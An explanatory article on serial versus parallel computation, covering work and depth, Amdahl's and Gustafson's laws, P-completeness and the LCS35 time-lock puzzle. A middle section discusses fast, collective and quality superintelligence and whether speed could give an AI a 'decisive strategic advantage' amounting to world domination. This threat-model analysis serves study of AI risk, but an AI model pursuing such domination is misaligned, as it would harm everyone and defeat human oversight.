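# Serial computing speed, problems that do not parallelise, and diminishing returns to computing power

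## Faster steps and more steps at once

Serial computing speed is the rate at which a computer, a brain or an organisation completes steps that depend on one another. Total computing power also counts steps done at the same time. The distinction matters because only some jobs can be split into parts that are done simultaneously. Ten thousand clerks can count the ballots of a national election in an evening because each can count a separate pile. Adding players to a chess game doesn't allow its moves to be chosen simultaneously, since nobody can choose the fortieth move until somebody has played the thirty-ninth.

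Engineers were already arguing in the 1950s and 1960s about whether to build faster processors or connect more of them. Economists ask a similar question about research, whether doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. Writers on artificial intelligence ask what would happen if a machine could think as a person does but thousands of times faster, and whether it could get ahead of everyone else. The answers depend on how much of the work must be done in sequence, and on how soon extra speed or computing power stops helping much.

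### Work and depth

A computation's *work* is the total number of steps it needs, regardless of how they are arranged. Its *serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before. This is also the running time with unlimited processors. Serial speed is the number of these dependent steps that a system completes per unit of time.

Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, a textbook chapter on computing with many processors, illustrate work and depth with addition. A clerk who adds 16 numbers by keeping a running total must make 15 additions in sequence, because each one needs the total so far. A team can add the numbers in pairs. Eight people each add one pair at the same time, then four of them add the results in pairs, then two, then one. The work is still 15 additions, but the depth falls from 15 to 4. For n numbers, the work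 is n − 1 and the depth is log₂ n, the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. A million numbers need 999,999 additions but a depth of about 20.

In repeated squaring, by contrast, each step needs the result of the one before. Starting with 3 and keeping only the last two digits after each squaring gives 9, 81, 61, 21 and 41. A helper assigned the fifth squaring can't start until the fourth is finished. With this method, n squarings have work n and depth n, so adding helpers doesn't speed them up.

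The words "by this method" are needed because depth is a property of an algorithm, and another algorithm for the same problem may have less. In the example, the sixth squaring gives 81 again, so the results repeat in a cycle of four, and we can work out that the millionth is 21 without squaring a million times. Keeping the last two digits is the same as keeping the remainder after division by 100. When the divisor has hundreds of digits, nobody has published a practical way to find the cycle without knowing the divisor's prime factors. An *inherently serial* problem is one for which no efficient algorithm has small serial depth. The claim that a problem is inherently serial is almost always a conjecture, and the theory of P-completeness, which the next section explains, supports many of these conjectures.

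Some jobs that seem to require one step after another can be done in parallel. Blelloch and Maggs describe finding the end of a list in which each item records only the address of the next. In a technique called pointer jumping, every item simultaneously replaces the address it holds with the address held by the next item. Each item then points two places ahead, then four after another round, then eight, so a list of a million items takes 20 rounds. This takes about 20 million updates in total, compared with one million steps for following the list item by item.

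The same trick would even apply to squaring. A table could list the result of squaring each possible value, and repeatedly combining the table with itself would give the result of two squarings at once, then four, then eight. For two-digit values, the table has 100 entries. For 600-digit values, it would have 10⁶⁰⁰, too many for any conceivable number of processors to fill in. This is why the definition of an inherently serial problem refers to *efficient* algorithms.

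### One task sooner, or more tasks a day

*Latency* is the time one task takes from start to end, and *throughput* is the number of tasks finished per unit of time. An office of ten translators, each of whom takes a day to translate a document, has a throughput of ten documents a day and a latency of one day. A single translator who worked ten times as fast would have the same throughput but a latency of a tenth of a day. A customer with ten documents would wait a day for the full set either way, but a customer with one urgent letter would get it back sooner from the fast translator.

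*Speedup* is the old running time divided by the new one. Richard Brent gave the standard bound for p processors in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). If a job has work W and depth D, p processors can finish it in at most W/p + D steps. To see why, note that the operations can be sorted into D levels, each of which needs only results from earlier levels. The processors complete one level at a time. A level with m operations takes m/p steps, rounded up, and the rounding adds less than one step. Summed over all levels, the operations take W/p steps and the rounding adds at most D.

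Any schedule on p processors takes at least W/p steps and at least D steps, two limits that Kuhn's university lecture course *Algorithm Theory* gives alongside Brent's bound. The largest possible speedup is therefore W/D. Adding a million numbers on 1,000 processors takes between 1,000 and 1,020 steps, and no number of processors could achieve a speedup of more than about 50,000. For a million successive squarings, W equals D, so the largest possible speedup is 1.

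Merge sort falls in between. It splits a list in two, sorts both halves at the same time, and merges them. Blelloch and Maggs show that if a single processor does each merge, the work grows as n log n and the depth grows as n, because the last merge has to pass through the whole list. The possible speedup then grows only as log n, which is roughly 10 or 20 for a million items. Merging in parallel removes most of this bottleneck, reducing the depth to roughly log n times log log n.

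### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

One serial stage can thus limit the speedup of a whole job. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made this his main argument against machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs were for what he called "data management housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the speedup to five to seven times, however fast the rest ran.

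Amdahl's paper contains no equation. The formula that now carries the name lets s stand for the share of a job's running time, measured on one processor, that is serial:

speedup on p processors = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

As p grows, the second term in the bottom line shrinks towards nothing and the speedup approaches 1/s. With 5% of the job serial the figures are these:

| Processors | Speedup | Gain per processor added since the row above |
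|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.003 |
| no limit | 20 | |

The last column shows *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of a resource adds less to the output than the unit before. A faster processor avoids this because it shortens the serial 5% along with everything else, so one that runs ten times as fast completes the whole job ten times as fast. It takes 19 ordinary processors to match it, and no number of ordinary processors can beat a single one that runs 20 times as fast. The two kinds of improvement multiply, so 100 processors, each ten times as fast as before, complete the job 168 times as fast as one ordinary processor.

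Two decades later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three scientific programs whose serial share lay between 0.4% and 0.8%. For a job of fixed size, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 at those shares. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. The difference arises because people usually buy a bigger machine to run a bigger job, with a finer grid or a more detailed model, in about the time they were willing to wait before. The parallel part of the job grows with the machine, while serial parts such as start-up and loading stay much the same. If s′ is the serial share of the time on a *parallel* machine with p processors, one processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)p times as long, and Gustafson took this as the speedup. With s′ at 5% and 100 processors, the speedup is about 95.

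The 95 and the earlier 17 do not conflict. A job that spends 5% of its time on serial work while 100 processors are running would spend only about 0.05% of its time on that work if one processor did everything. With a serial share of 0.05%, Amdahl's formula also gives about 95. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued along these lines that the two laws are identical and that the dispute arose from a misunderstanding of both.

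Gustafson changed the view of which jobs matter, but his reply has limits. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from the same month, pointed out that more work is not the same as a larger problem. In many scientific methods the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If it grows as the cube, 1,000 times the processors can handle a problem only ten times as large in the same time. Gustafson also lists the number of time steps among the settings that users increase when they get a better machine. In an ordinary simulation each time step needs the one before, so adding steps lengthens a chain that extra processors do not shorten. The reply also does not help someone who wants one particular answer sooner.

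### Why a fast machine can stand in for many slow ones

A machine that runs k times as fast as an ordinary one can do the work of k ordinary machines in the same time. It carries out one step for machine 1, one for machine 2, and so on up to machine k, all in the time an ordinary machine takes to complete one step. A group of k ordinary machines cannot in general match the fast machine. On a chain of squarings, for example, the group is no faster than a single ordinary machine.

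This is the asymmetry argument, and Brent's bound quantifies it. Measured in ordinary steps, the fast machine always takes W/k and the group takes between W/k and W/k + D, so the group finishes at most D steps later. When k is 1,000, the fast machine adds a million numbers in about 1,000 steps and leads by at most 20 steps, or 2%. It does a million successive squarings 1,000 times faster than the group. The fast machine is never slower than the group, but it is hardly faster on jobs with far more parallelism than k.

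The argument also relies on some idealisations. To take turns, the fast machine must hold the unfinished work of all k machines, so it needs as much memory as the whole group and must fetch from it k times as quickly. Brent's paper explicitly ignores the time for fetching data, storing results and passing messages. Blelloch and Maggs call the usual shared-memory model controversial because no real machine can reach any word of a shared memory in a single step. A processor ten times as fast, attached to memory of the old speed, gains very little on a job that consists mostly of fetching data from memory.

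A single fast machine mostly has the advantage in communication, because it doesn't have to exchange data with other machines. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would do only 1.8 times the work of one, because they would interfere with each other. Designers can hide some of the delay by giving each processor several tasks, so that it works on one while a message for another is on its way. This requires more tasks that can run at once than there are processors, which a chain of dependent steps doesn't provide. On the other hand, k machines can be in k places at once, and a faster machine doesn't speed up events in the outside world. If 5% of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments or other people, Amdahl's formula applies with the waiting as the fixed part, so even an infinitely fast machine would finish the project only 20 times faster.

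The argument assumes that one machine k times as fast costs the same as k ordinary ones. In 1967 the single machine was the better value. Amdahl cited data in which performance rose with the square of cost, so twice the hardware in one system should give four times the performance. Two processors side by side took 2.2 times the hardware to give 1.8 times the performance. By the time Blelloch and Maggs wrote, further gains in the speed of sequential computers were coming "at greater and greater cost", which is why builders had turned to parallel machines. Suppose a processor ten times as fast costs as much as 100 ordinary ones. By Amdahl's formula, the 100 ordinary processors finish first if less than about 9% of the job is serial. The choice therefore depends largely on what extra speed costs in present AI systems, which a later section covers.

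### Fast minds, many minds and better minds

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the distinction from machines to minds by separating three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively.

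Speed superintelligence corresponds to higher serial speed, and collective superintelligence to more processors. Quality superintelligence is closer to having a better algorithm, since someone who spots the cycle in the squarings finishes before a faster person who doesn't. This limits what restricting hardware can achieve. *Artificial Stupidity* proposes restricting an AI's memory and clock speed to keep it near the human level, but concedes that a system held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality.

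*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the fact that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the quickest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if reproducing the effect of one firing took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, human-style thought could run 10,000 times faster than in a brain, fitting more than a year of thinking into an hour. The estimate covers only serial depth, not how much hardware such a mind would need or whether anyone knows how to build it. Brains do little in sequence. At a hundred firings a second, a one-second judgement can use a chain of at most about a hundred firings, with a very large number of neurons working in parallel.

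Present AI systems resemble a collective more than a single fast mind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, much as today's language models do. The asymmetry argument also applies to whether such a collective could make up for a lack of serial speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argues that a collective has to break its task into parts, has more communication overhead, and contains no single member as fast as a comparable fast mind. It seems to follow that the fast mind can do anything the collective can do, at least as well. For example, a person at ten times normal speed can look up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one.

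The post also raises the objection that a group combines people with different knowledge and approaches, and answers that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. That answer works well for a machine that can load another machine's memory and continue from there. It is weaker for a mind with one education and one set of habits, which may spend its ten years of thought on the same mistaken approach it would have taken in one year.

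### Two meanings of "decisive"

People who call speed decisive may mean either of two things. The more modest is that speed can determine whether a single problem is solved by its deadline. Blelloch and Maggs note that a weather forecast is useful only if the program finishes before the weather arrives. If a chain of dependent steps takes 30 days at ordinary speed and the answer is due in a week, a processor five times as fast finishes on day 6, while a million ordinary processors finish on day 30. If the answer were due in two months, both would meet the deadline and the extra speed would not matter.

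The larger meaning is what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry defines it as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. It adds that the threshold depends on the situation, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the holder might have to withstand every present and future attack. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an attacker may need only strong superiority on one or two dimensions, as small advantages were enough for the Spanish conquistadors.

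A system could be decisive in the modest sense many times without coming close to being decisive in the larger sense. For that, its fast answers would have to concern the things that power depends on, and its rivals would have to lack both a parallel route to the same answers and the time to wait for them. In Bostrom's view the transition is easier, because any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two, so a lead in speed need not remain only a lead in speed. A later section weighs the case for and against such a lead, which depends partly on how many problems must be solved one step at a time.

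## Problems believed not to parallelise

To prove that a problem is inherently serial, one would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm with small depth. Nobody has done this for any problem that a single processor can solve efficiently. Complexity theorists have instead shown, for many of the problems that resist parallel methods, that a fast parallel algorithm for any one of them would give fast parallel algorithms for every problem that a single processor can solve efficiently.

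### P and NC

The theory deals mainly with yes-or-no questions about an input of n symbols, such as whether a network of pipes can carry at least 500 litres a second between two points. *P* is the class of such problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. *NC* is the class that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. In *Limits to Parallel Computation* (1995), Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo trace the name to Stephen Cook, who called it "Nick's Class" after Nick Pippenger.

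One example is sorting n items with n² processors. Each processor compares one pair of items. The number of comparisons an item wins gives its place in the sorted list, and adding up the wins in pairs takes log₂ n rounds. A thousand items take one round of comparisons and about ten of additions. The method achieves this small depth by doing much more work, using a million processors where a single processor could sort the list with about 10,000 comparisons.

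Boolean circuits give a finer scale. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) defines NCᵏ as the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with depth at most proportional to (log n)ᵏ. Each gate may have only a bounded number of inputs, and a simple procedure must be able to write out the circuit for each n. Multiplying two numbers is in NC¹, and finding the rank of a matrix is in NC².

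*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) gives figures for these classes for inputs of 64,000 to a million symbols, where log n is 16 to 20 and (log n)² is 256 to 400. But for a million symbols (log n)³ is about 8,000, while √n, which is not polylogarithmic, is only 1,000. Membership in NC describes how the time grows and does not guarantee a short time at any particular size.

One processor can do the work of polynomially many processors by simulating them in turn, so every problem in NC is also in P. The P versus NC question is whether P contains any other problems.

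### What makes a problem P-complete

A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a procedure that converts every input for A into an input for B with the same answer. A problem is *P-complete* if it is in P and every problem in P has a reduction to it that takes polylogarithmic time on polynomially many processors.

The conversion from A to B must be fast in parallel, because a conversion that could take polynomial time might solve A itself and output a trivial question, such as whether a certain digit is 1. Almost every problem in P would then count as complete. When the conversion is fast, a fast parallel algorithm for B also gives one for A, since converting the input and solving B both take polylogarithmic time. So if any P-complete problem is in NC, all of P is.

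### Turning a program into a circuit

The best-known P-complete problem is the *circuit value problem*. The task is to determine whether a given Boolean circuit outputs 1 when each of its input wires is set to a given value, 0 or 1. A single processor can evaluate the gates in order, so the problem is in P. Richard Ladner showed in 1975 that it is P-complete by showing how to turn any polynomial-time program into a circuit.

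For any problem in P, some Turing machine solves it in at most T steps, where T is a polynomial in n. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of cells that each hold one symbol and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, then moves at most one cell left or right. It can imitate an ordinary computer with only a polynomial slowdown. In T steps the head can move at most T cells from where it started, so only 2T + 1 cells can affect the computation.

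The machine's whole situation after each step can be written as a row. For each cell, the row records the symbol, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state. This takes a fixed number of bits per cell, because the machine has a fixed number of symbols and states.

A cell's contents after the next step depend only on the current contents of that cell and its two neighbours. If the head is on none of the three, the cell stays the same. If the head is on the left neighbour and the machine's rules move it right, it arrives in this cell. The same small circuit can compute the new contents from the three old ones for every cell and every step, so a layer with one copy per cell carries out one time step for the whole tape. The complete circuit has T such layers. The first takes the problem's input, and each later layer takes its inputs from the one before. After the last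 layer, further gates check whether the machine has stopped in its "yes" state, so the circuit outputs 1 exactly when the program answers yes.

A program that runs for 1,000 steps becomes 1,000 layers of 2,001 copies, about two million in all. The size grows as T², which is polynomial. The layout is regular, so a processor can write out any copy from its row and column numbers without looking at the rest. With one processor per copy, the conversion takes polylogarithmic time, which completes the proof.

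The circuit has one layer per time step, so evaluating it layer by layer takes about as long as running the program. An algorithm that could evaluate every deep circuit in polylogarithmic time could also compute the result of any polynomial-time program without going through its steps one by one. The conjecture that P ≠ NC rests on the intuition that no such algorithm exists.

### Chains that remain and chains that disappear

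Leslie Goldschlager showed that the circuit value problem stays P-complete without NOT gates, and this version reduces easily to *Horn satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a set of facts, rules such as "if A and B, then C", and prohibitions such as "not D" can all hold together. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output g becomes the rule "if a and b, then g". An OR gate becomes two rules, "if a, then g" and "if b, then g". The input wires set to 1 become facts, and a prohibition rules out an output of 1. The statements conflict exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Each newly derived fact may trigger another rule, so the dependence of one gate on another becomes a chain of deductions.

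Other P-complete problems look nothing like circuits. The table compares some of them with problems that also seem to require working one step at a time but have fast parallel algorithms.

| Problem | What it asks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Horn satisfiability | Can these facts, rules and prohibitions all hold? | P-complete |
| Linear programming | What is the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints? | P-complete |
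| Maximum flow | How much can a network carry from one point to another? | P-complete |
| Graph connectivity | Is there a route between two points? | In NC |
| Determinant | What is the determinant of a matrix? | In NC |
| Maximum matching | What is the largest number of compatible pairs? | Fast parallel algorithm that makes random choices |

Graph connectivity can be solved in parallel, even though someone walking through a maze has to reach one junction before going on to the next. A parallel algorithm starts with a table of all pairs of junctions that a single passage joins. In each round it adds every pair that has some third junction linked to both, which doubles the length of the routes the table covers. A maze with a million junctions takes 20 rounds, each with about 20 steps in sequence to combine the possibilities. However, each round considers about 10¹⁸ triples of junctions, so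 the algorithm is far from practical for a maze of this size.

Small restrictions can also make a problem parallelisable. Greenlaw and colleagues note that linear programming has a fast parallel algorithm when each constraint involves at most two variables, and maximum flow has one when every capacity is 0 or 1. They advise designers against building larger parallel algorithms around general linear programming or flow problems, and suggest trying to formulate the problem as matching instead.

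### The same problem with a different answer allowed

The clearest contrast concerns a host with a list of guests, some of whom refuse to be in the same room. The host wants a *maximal independent set*, a group of guests who all accept each other's company and to which nobody else on the list can be added without a conflict. The group need not be the largest possible. Suppose Anna has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with David. If the host goes down the list in alphabetical order and invites everyone who gets on with those already invited, the group is Anna and Carla. Ben and David would also work, as would Anna and David.

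The group that the host gets by going down the list is the *lexicographically first* maximal independent set, and deciding whether a given guest belongs to it is P-complete. The host invites a guest exactly when that guest has not quarrelled with anyone already invited. Similarly, a NOR gate outputs 1 exactly when all its inputs are 0, and any circuit can be built from NOR gates. Such a circuit becomes a guest list if each input and gate is a guest, each wire is a quarrel, and each gate comes after whatever feeds it. An extra guest at the top of the list, who has quarrelled with every input set to 0, keeps those inputs out. The host then evaluates the circuit by going down the list, and invites the last guest if and only if the circuit outputs 1.

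If any maximal independent set will do, the chain of dependent decisions is unnecessary. Richard Karp and Avi Wigderson found a fast parallel algorithm in the mid-1980s, and Michael Luby soon found a much simpler one. In one version of Luby's method, every guest still under consideration draws a random number. The host invites each guest whose number is lower than those of all the remaining guests they have quarrelled with, then crosses the invited guests and their opponents off the list. Each round removes, on average, a fixed fraction of the remaining quarrels, so the number of rounds grows only as log n. Luby also showed how to do without the random choices, which puts the problem in NC.

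Both versions have the same guests and quarrels. The long chain came from requiring the answer produced by taking the list in a particular order. The host loses nothing by dropping an order that is only alphabetical, but if the order reflects seniority and the host has to respect it, the chain is part of the task.

Depth-first search, which explores a maze by pressing on until stuck and then backing up, shows a similar contrast. John Reif's 1985 paper *Depth-first Search is Inherently Sequential* concerned a search that must always take the first available exit in a given order. But if any depth-first route is acceptable, a fast parallel algorithm that makes random choices can find one.

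### How far any program can be sped up

No computation is completely serial if the number of processors is unlimited. Dymond and Tompa proved in *Speedups of deterministic machines by synchronous parallel machines* (1985) that a parallel machine can complete T steps of a Turing machine in about √T steps. In √T steps the Turing machine's head can move at most √T cells, so what happens in that time depends only on the machine's internal state and the nearby cells. The parallel machine assigns a processor to every possible combination of these, and all the processors work out the next √T steps at the same time. It then follows the actual computation with about √T look-ups in the table of results.

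This requires an exponential number of processors. For a million steps, each entry in the table covers 1,000 steps and depends on 2,001 cells. Even with only two symbols, these cells can be filled in more than 10⁶⁰⁰ ways. The table of squares in the previous section failed for the same reason.

Dymond and Tompa left open how much a polynomial number of processors could speed up a computation. Williams's *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits* reduced the time for a computation of T steps to about T/log T, for a general model of computation. Ignoring constant factors, this shortens a chain of a million steps 20-fold and one of a trillion steps 40-fold. If P equalled NC, the time for every problem in P would fall to a power of the logarithm of the input size.

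Twenty years later, *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) showed that any computation of t steps on a Turing machine can be done with only about √(t log t) cells of memory. A machine with m bits of memory has roughly 2ᵐ possible situations, each of which leads to exactly one other. Pointer jumping, the technique for reaching the end of a list, can follow all these links at once and reach the final situation in about m rounds. This again gives a parallel time of about √t and requires exponentially many processors.

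The same theorem implies that a circuit of s gates can be evaluated with about √s memory. If P equalled NC, a power of log s would be enough. Cook found the first P-complete problem in 1973 while asking whether so little memory could suffice for every problem in P.

### Why polynomials can be computed in few steps

Algebra allows a speedup that needs far fewer gates. An *algebraic circuit* starts from variables and constants and combines them by addition and multiplication. In 1983 Leslie Valiant, Sven Skyum, Stuart Berkowitz and Charles Rackoff showed that if such a circuit has polynomial size and computes a polynomial of polynomial degree, another circuit of polynomial size computes the same polynomial with a depth of only about (log n)², even if the original circuit is one long chain.

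Their method writes the polynomial as a sum of products whose factors have at most about half its degree, then does the same to each factor. A polynomial of degree d needs about log d rounds. Each round adds many terms, which takes logarithmic depth when they are added in pairs.

The determinant of an n × n matrix is usually computed by Gaussian elimination, which clears one column at a time. Each stage needs the result of the one before, so a matrix with 1,000 rows takes about 1,000 stages. But the determinant is a polynomial of degree n, and Berkowitz found a polynomial-size circuit for it that uses only additions and multiplications. The theorem therefore gives a circuit with depth proportional to (log n)², which is about 100 for n = 1,000.

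The condition on the degree excludes repeated squaring. Squaring a variable n times gives a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ, and one multiplication at most doubles the degree, so every algebraic circuit for it needs n multiplications in a row. This proof applies only to algebraic circuits. It does not cover a computer that squares numbers and takes remainders, because the computer can also work on the individual digits.

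### Whether P differs from NC

In Greenlaw and colleagues' account, the evidence for P ≠ NC is mostly that attempts to find large, general parallel speedups have failed. Methods that work on every program give only small speedups, methods that give large speedups work only on restricted programs, and some natural ways of trying to do better provably fail. This is reasonable evidence but not proof. Computer scientists also failed for decades to find an algorithm that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem that a later section covers, before AI systems refuted it in October 2026.

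Theorists have not yet proved that even much smaller classes differ from P. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with a depth that does not grow with the input, if they may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. The class matters for language models, as a later section explains. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, which lies inside NC, which lies inside P. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as widely believed but unproven. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still listed a superpolynomial lower bound for general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. Whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹ and whether NC differs from P both appear to have been open questions at the beginning of December 2026. It therefore remains conceivable, though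 hardly anyone believes it, that all these classes are the same and constant-depth circuits can solve every problem in P.

Open problems in this field have been solved quickly of late. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, each with a formal version in the proof language Lean. *VP* is the class of polynomials that the 1983 theorem covers, those of polynomial degree with algebraic circuits of polynomial size. *VNP* also allows sums of exponentially many values of such a polynomial. The standard example is the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every term has a plus sign. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Aaronson (2026) compares the two proofs in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both show that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs a circuit larger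 than any polynomial in n. Anthropic's proof gives a size at least exponential in (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's gives one at least exponential in (log n)^(5/4).

This separation is between easy and hard problems, whereas P versus NC concerns shallow and deep circuits. The 1983 theorem had already shown that everything in VP can be computed by shallow algebraic circuits. If P and NC behaved like their algebraic counterparts, they would be equal.

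The result also does not carry over to Boolean circuits. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the Boolean counterpart would be a proof that polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)² cannot count the solutions of problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. VP ≠ VNP does not imply this, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. For example, a fast randomised method can tell whether an algebraic circuit of the VP kind computes anything other than zero, but the corresponding question is NP-complete even for Boolean circuits only two layers deep. Even a proof of the Boolean counterpart would concern counting problems that probably lie outside P, and would not show how deep circuits for problems inside P must be.

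Other lower bounds from the same week concern work rather than depth. One OpenAI paper proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions in an algebraic circuit. Bill Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that this bound has no proven Boolean counterpart. The paper also contained a lower bound for Boolean circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different, which Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives as n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive constant a. Earlier bounds for general circuits grew only in proportion to the input, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). Both tasks still parallelise very well, because each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, and after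 a parallel sort, every processor can compare one pair of neighbours in the list.

Experts disagree about how close P versus NP is to being resolved. Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity describes it as still far out of reach for people and machines. Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96% and would not guess whether a proof was a week or a year away. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some problems in NP lie outside P, but it would leave P versus NC open.

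### What P-completeness leaves open

Even if P ≠ NC, a P-complete problem may allow a large speedup. Suppose a circuit has a million gates arranged in 1,000 layers of 1,000. A thousand processors can evaluate it one layer at a time in 1,000 steps, which is 1,000 times as fast as one processor. The conjecture rules out only algorithms that take polylogarithmic time on all inputs as the inputs grow. It would allow an algorithm whose time grew as √n, which would be fast enough for many purposes.

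The conjecture also concerns the worst case, and the inputs that force a long chain may be rare. Guy Blelloch, Jeremy Fineman and Julian Shun showed in 2012 that if the guest list is in random order, the chains of dependent decisions are almost always short, at most about (log n)² long, whatever the pattern of quarrels. In each round, the host can decide about everyone whose earlier opponents already have an answer, and the final guests are exactly those the host would get by going down the list one by one. This method needs many rounds only on specially arranged lists, like the one that imitates a circuit.

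A problem can also lack a known fast parallel algorithm without being P-complete. Nobody has shown that repeated squaring with remainders is P-complete, so a fast parallel algorithm for it might exist even if P ≠ NC. The conjecture that it must be computed one step after another is therefore separate from the conjecture that P ≠ NC.

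## Real chains of steps: when speed decided and when a way round was found

The LCS35 puzzle was a long public test of repeated squaring with remainders. In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule that would be opened when someone solved the puzzle. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest designed the puzzle to take about 35 years, however many computers the solver owned.

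### A puzzle made of squarings

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) introduced the method in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*. They wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a chosen date. A bidder might want to keep an auction bid sealed until bidding closed, or a diarist to keep a diary private for fifty years. Encrypting the message with a short key and leaving the solver to try every key would not work well, because a thousand computers can search a thousand times faster than one, and a lucky solver may find the key early.

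They used repeated squaring instead. The puzzle-maker multiplies two large secret primes to get n, then publishes n and the number of squarings, t. The solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The final result unlocks the message. If n is 77, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on, and the tenth is 16.

Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip the chain. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024 (2¹⁰). By a theorem of Euler's, 2 raised to the power (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, so subtracting multiples of 60 from the exponent doesn't change the answer. Subtracting 17 × 60 from 1,024 leaves 4, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. In LCS35, n has 616 digits and t is 79,685,186,856,218, according to The Register (2019). Rivest knew the primes, so he could find the answer with only about 2,100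 squarings instead of the 80 trillion everyone else needed.

Without the primes, the solver doesn't know the number that corresponds to 60, and finding it is as hard as factoring n. Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to divide the squarings among computers, though each squaring allows a little parallelism.

### The solutions of 2019

To choose t, Rivest had to forecast how fast computers would become. He explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that a computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings a second in Java. He assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, for a total increase of about 65-fold.

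Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the answer on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computation, according to Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). A team called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after two months. The table gives the average speeds these times imply.

| Machine | Squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
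| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 840 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2034 | 195,000 | 13 years |
| Fabrot's processor | 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Cryptophage's hardware | 15 million | 2 months |

Fabrot used an ordinary PC processor (an Intel Core i7-6700) and a free library for arithmetic on large numbers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. The processor averaged four times the speed Rivest forecast for 2034. Some of this gain probably came from software, since an optimised library does the same arithmetic much faster than a plain Java program.

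Cryptophage used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for a single task, and a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University. The team still had to do all 80 trillion squarings in order, so a thousand more PCs like Fabrot's would have made no difference, but each squaring took about a twentieth of the time. Cryptophage started about three years after Fabrot and finished 25 days after him, so it would have won if it had started a month earlier.

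Rivest then set a harder puzzle with a 3,072-bit n and 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as before (ScienceBlogs, *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle*, 2019). MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an estimate of at least 15 years to solve it. At Cryptophage's speed it would take 150 years, even without allowing for the extra time that longer numbers take, so finishing in 15 years would require an average of ten times that speed.

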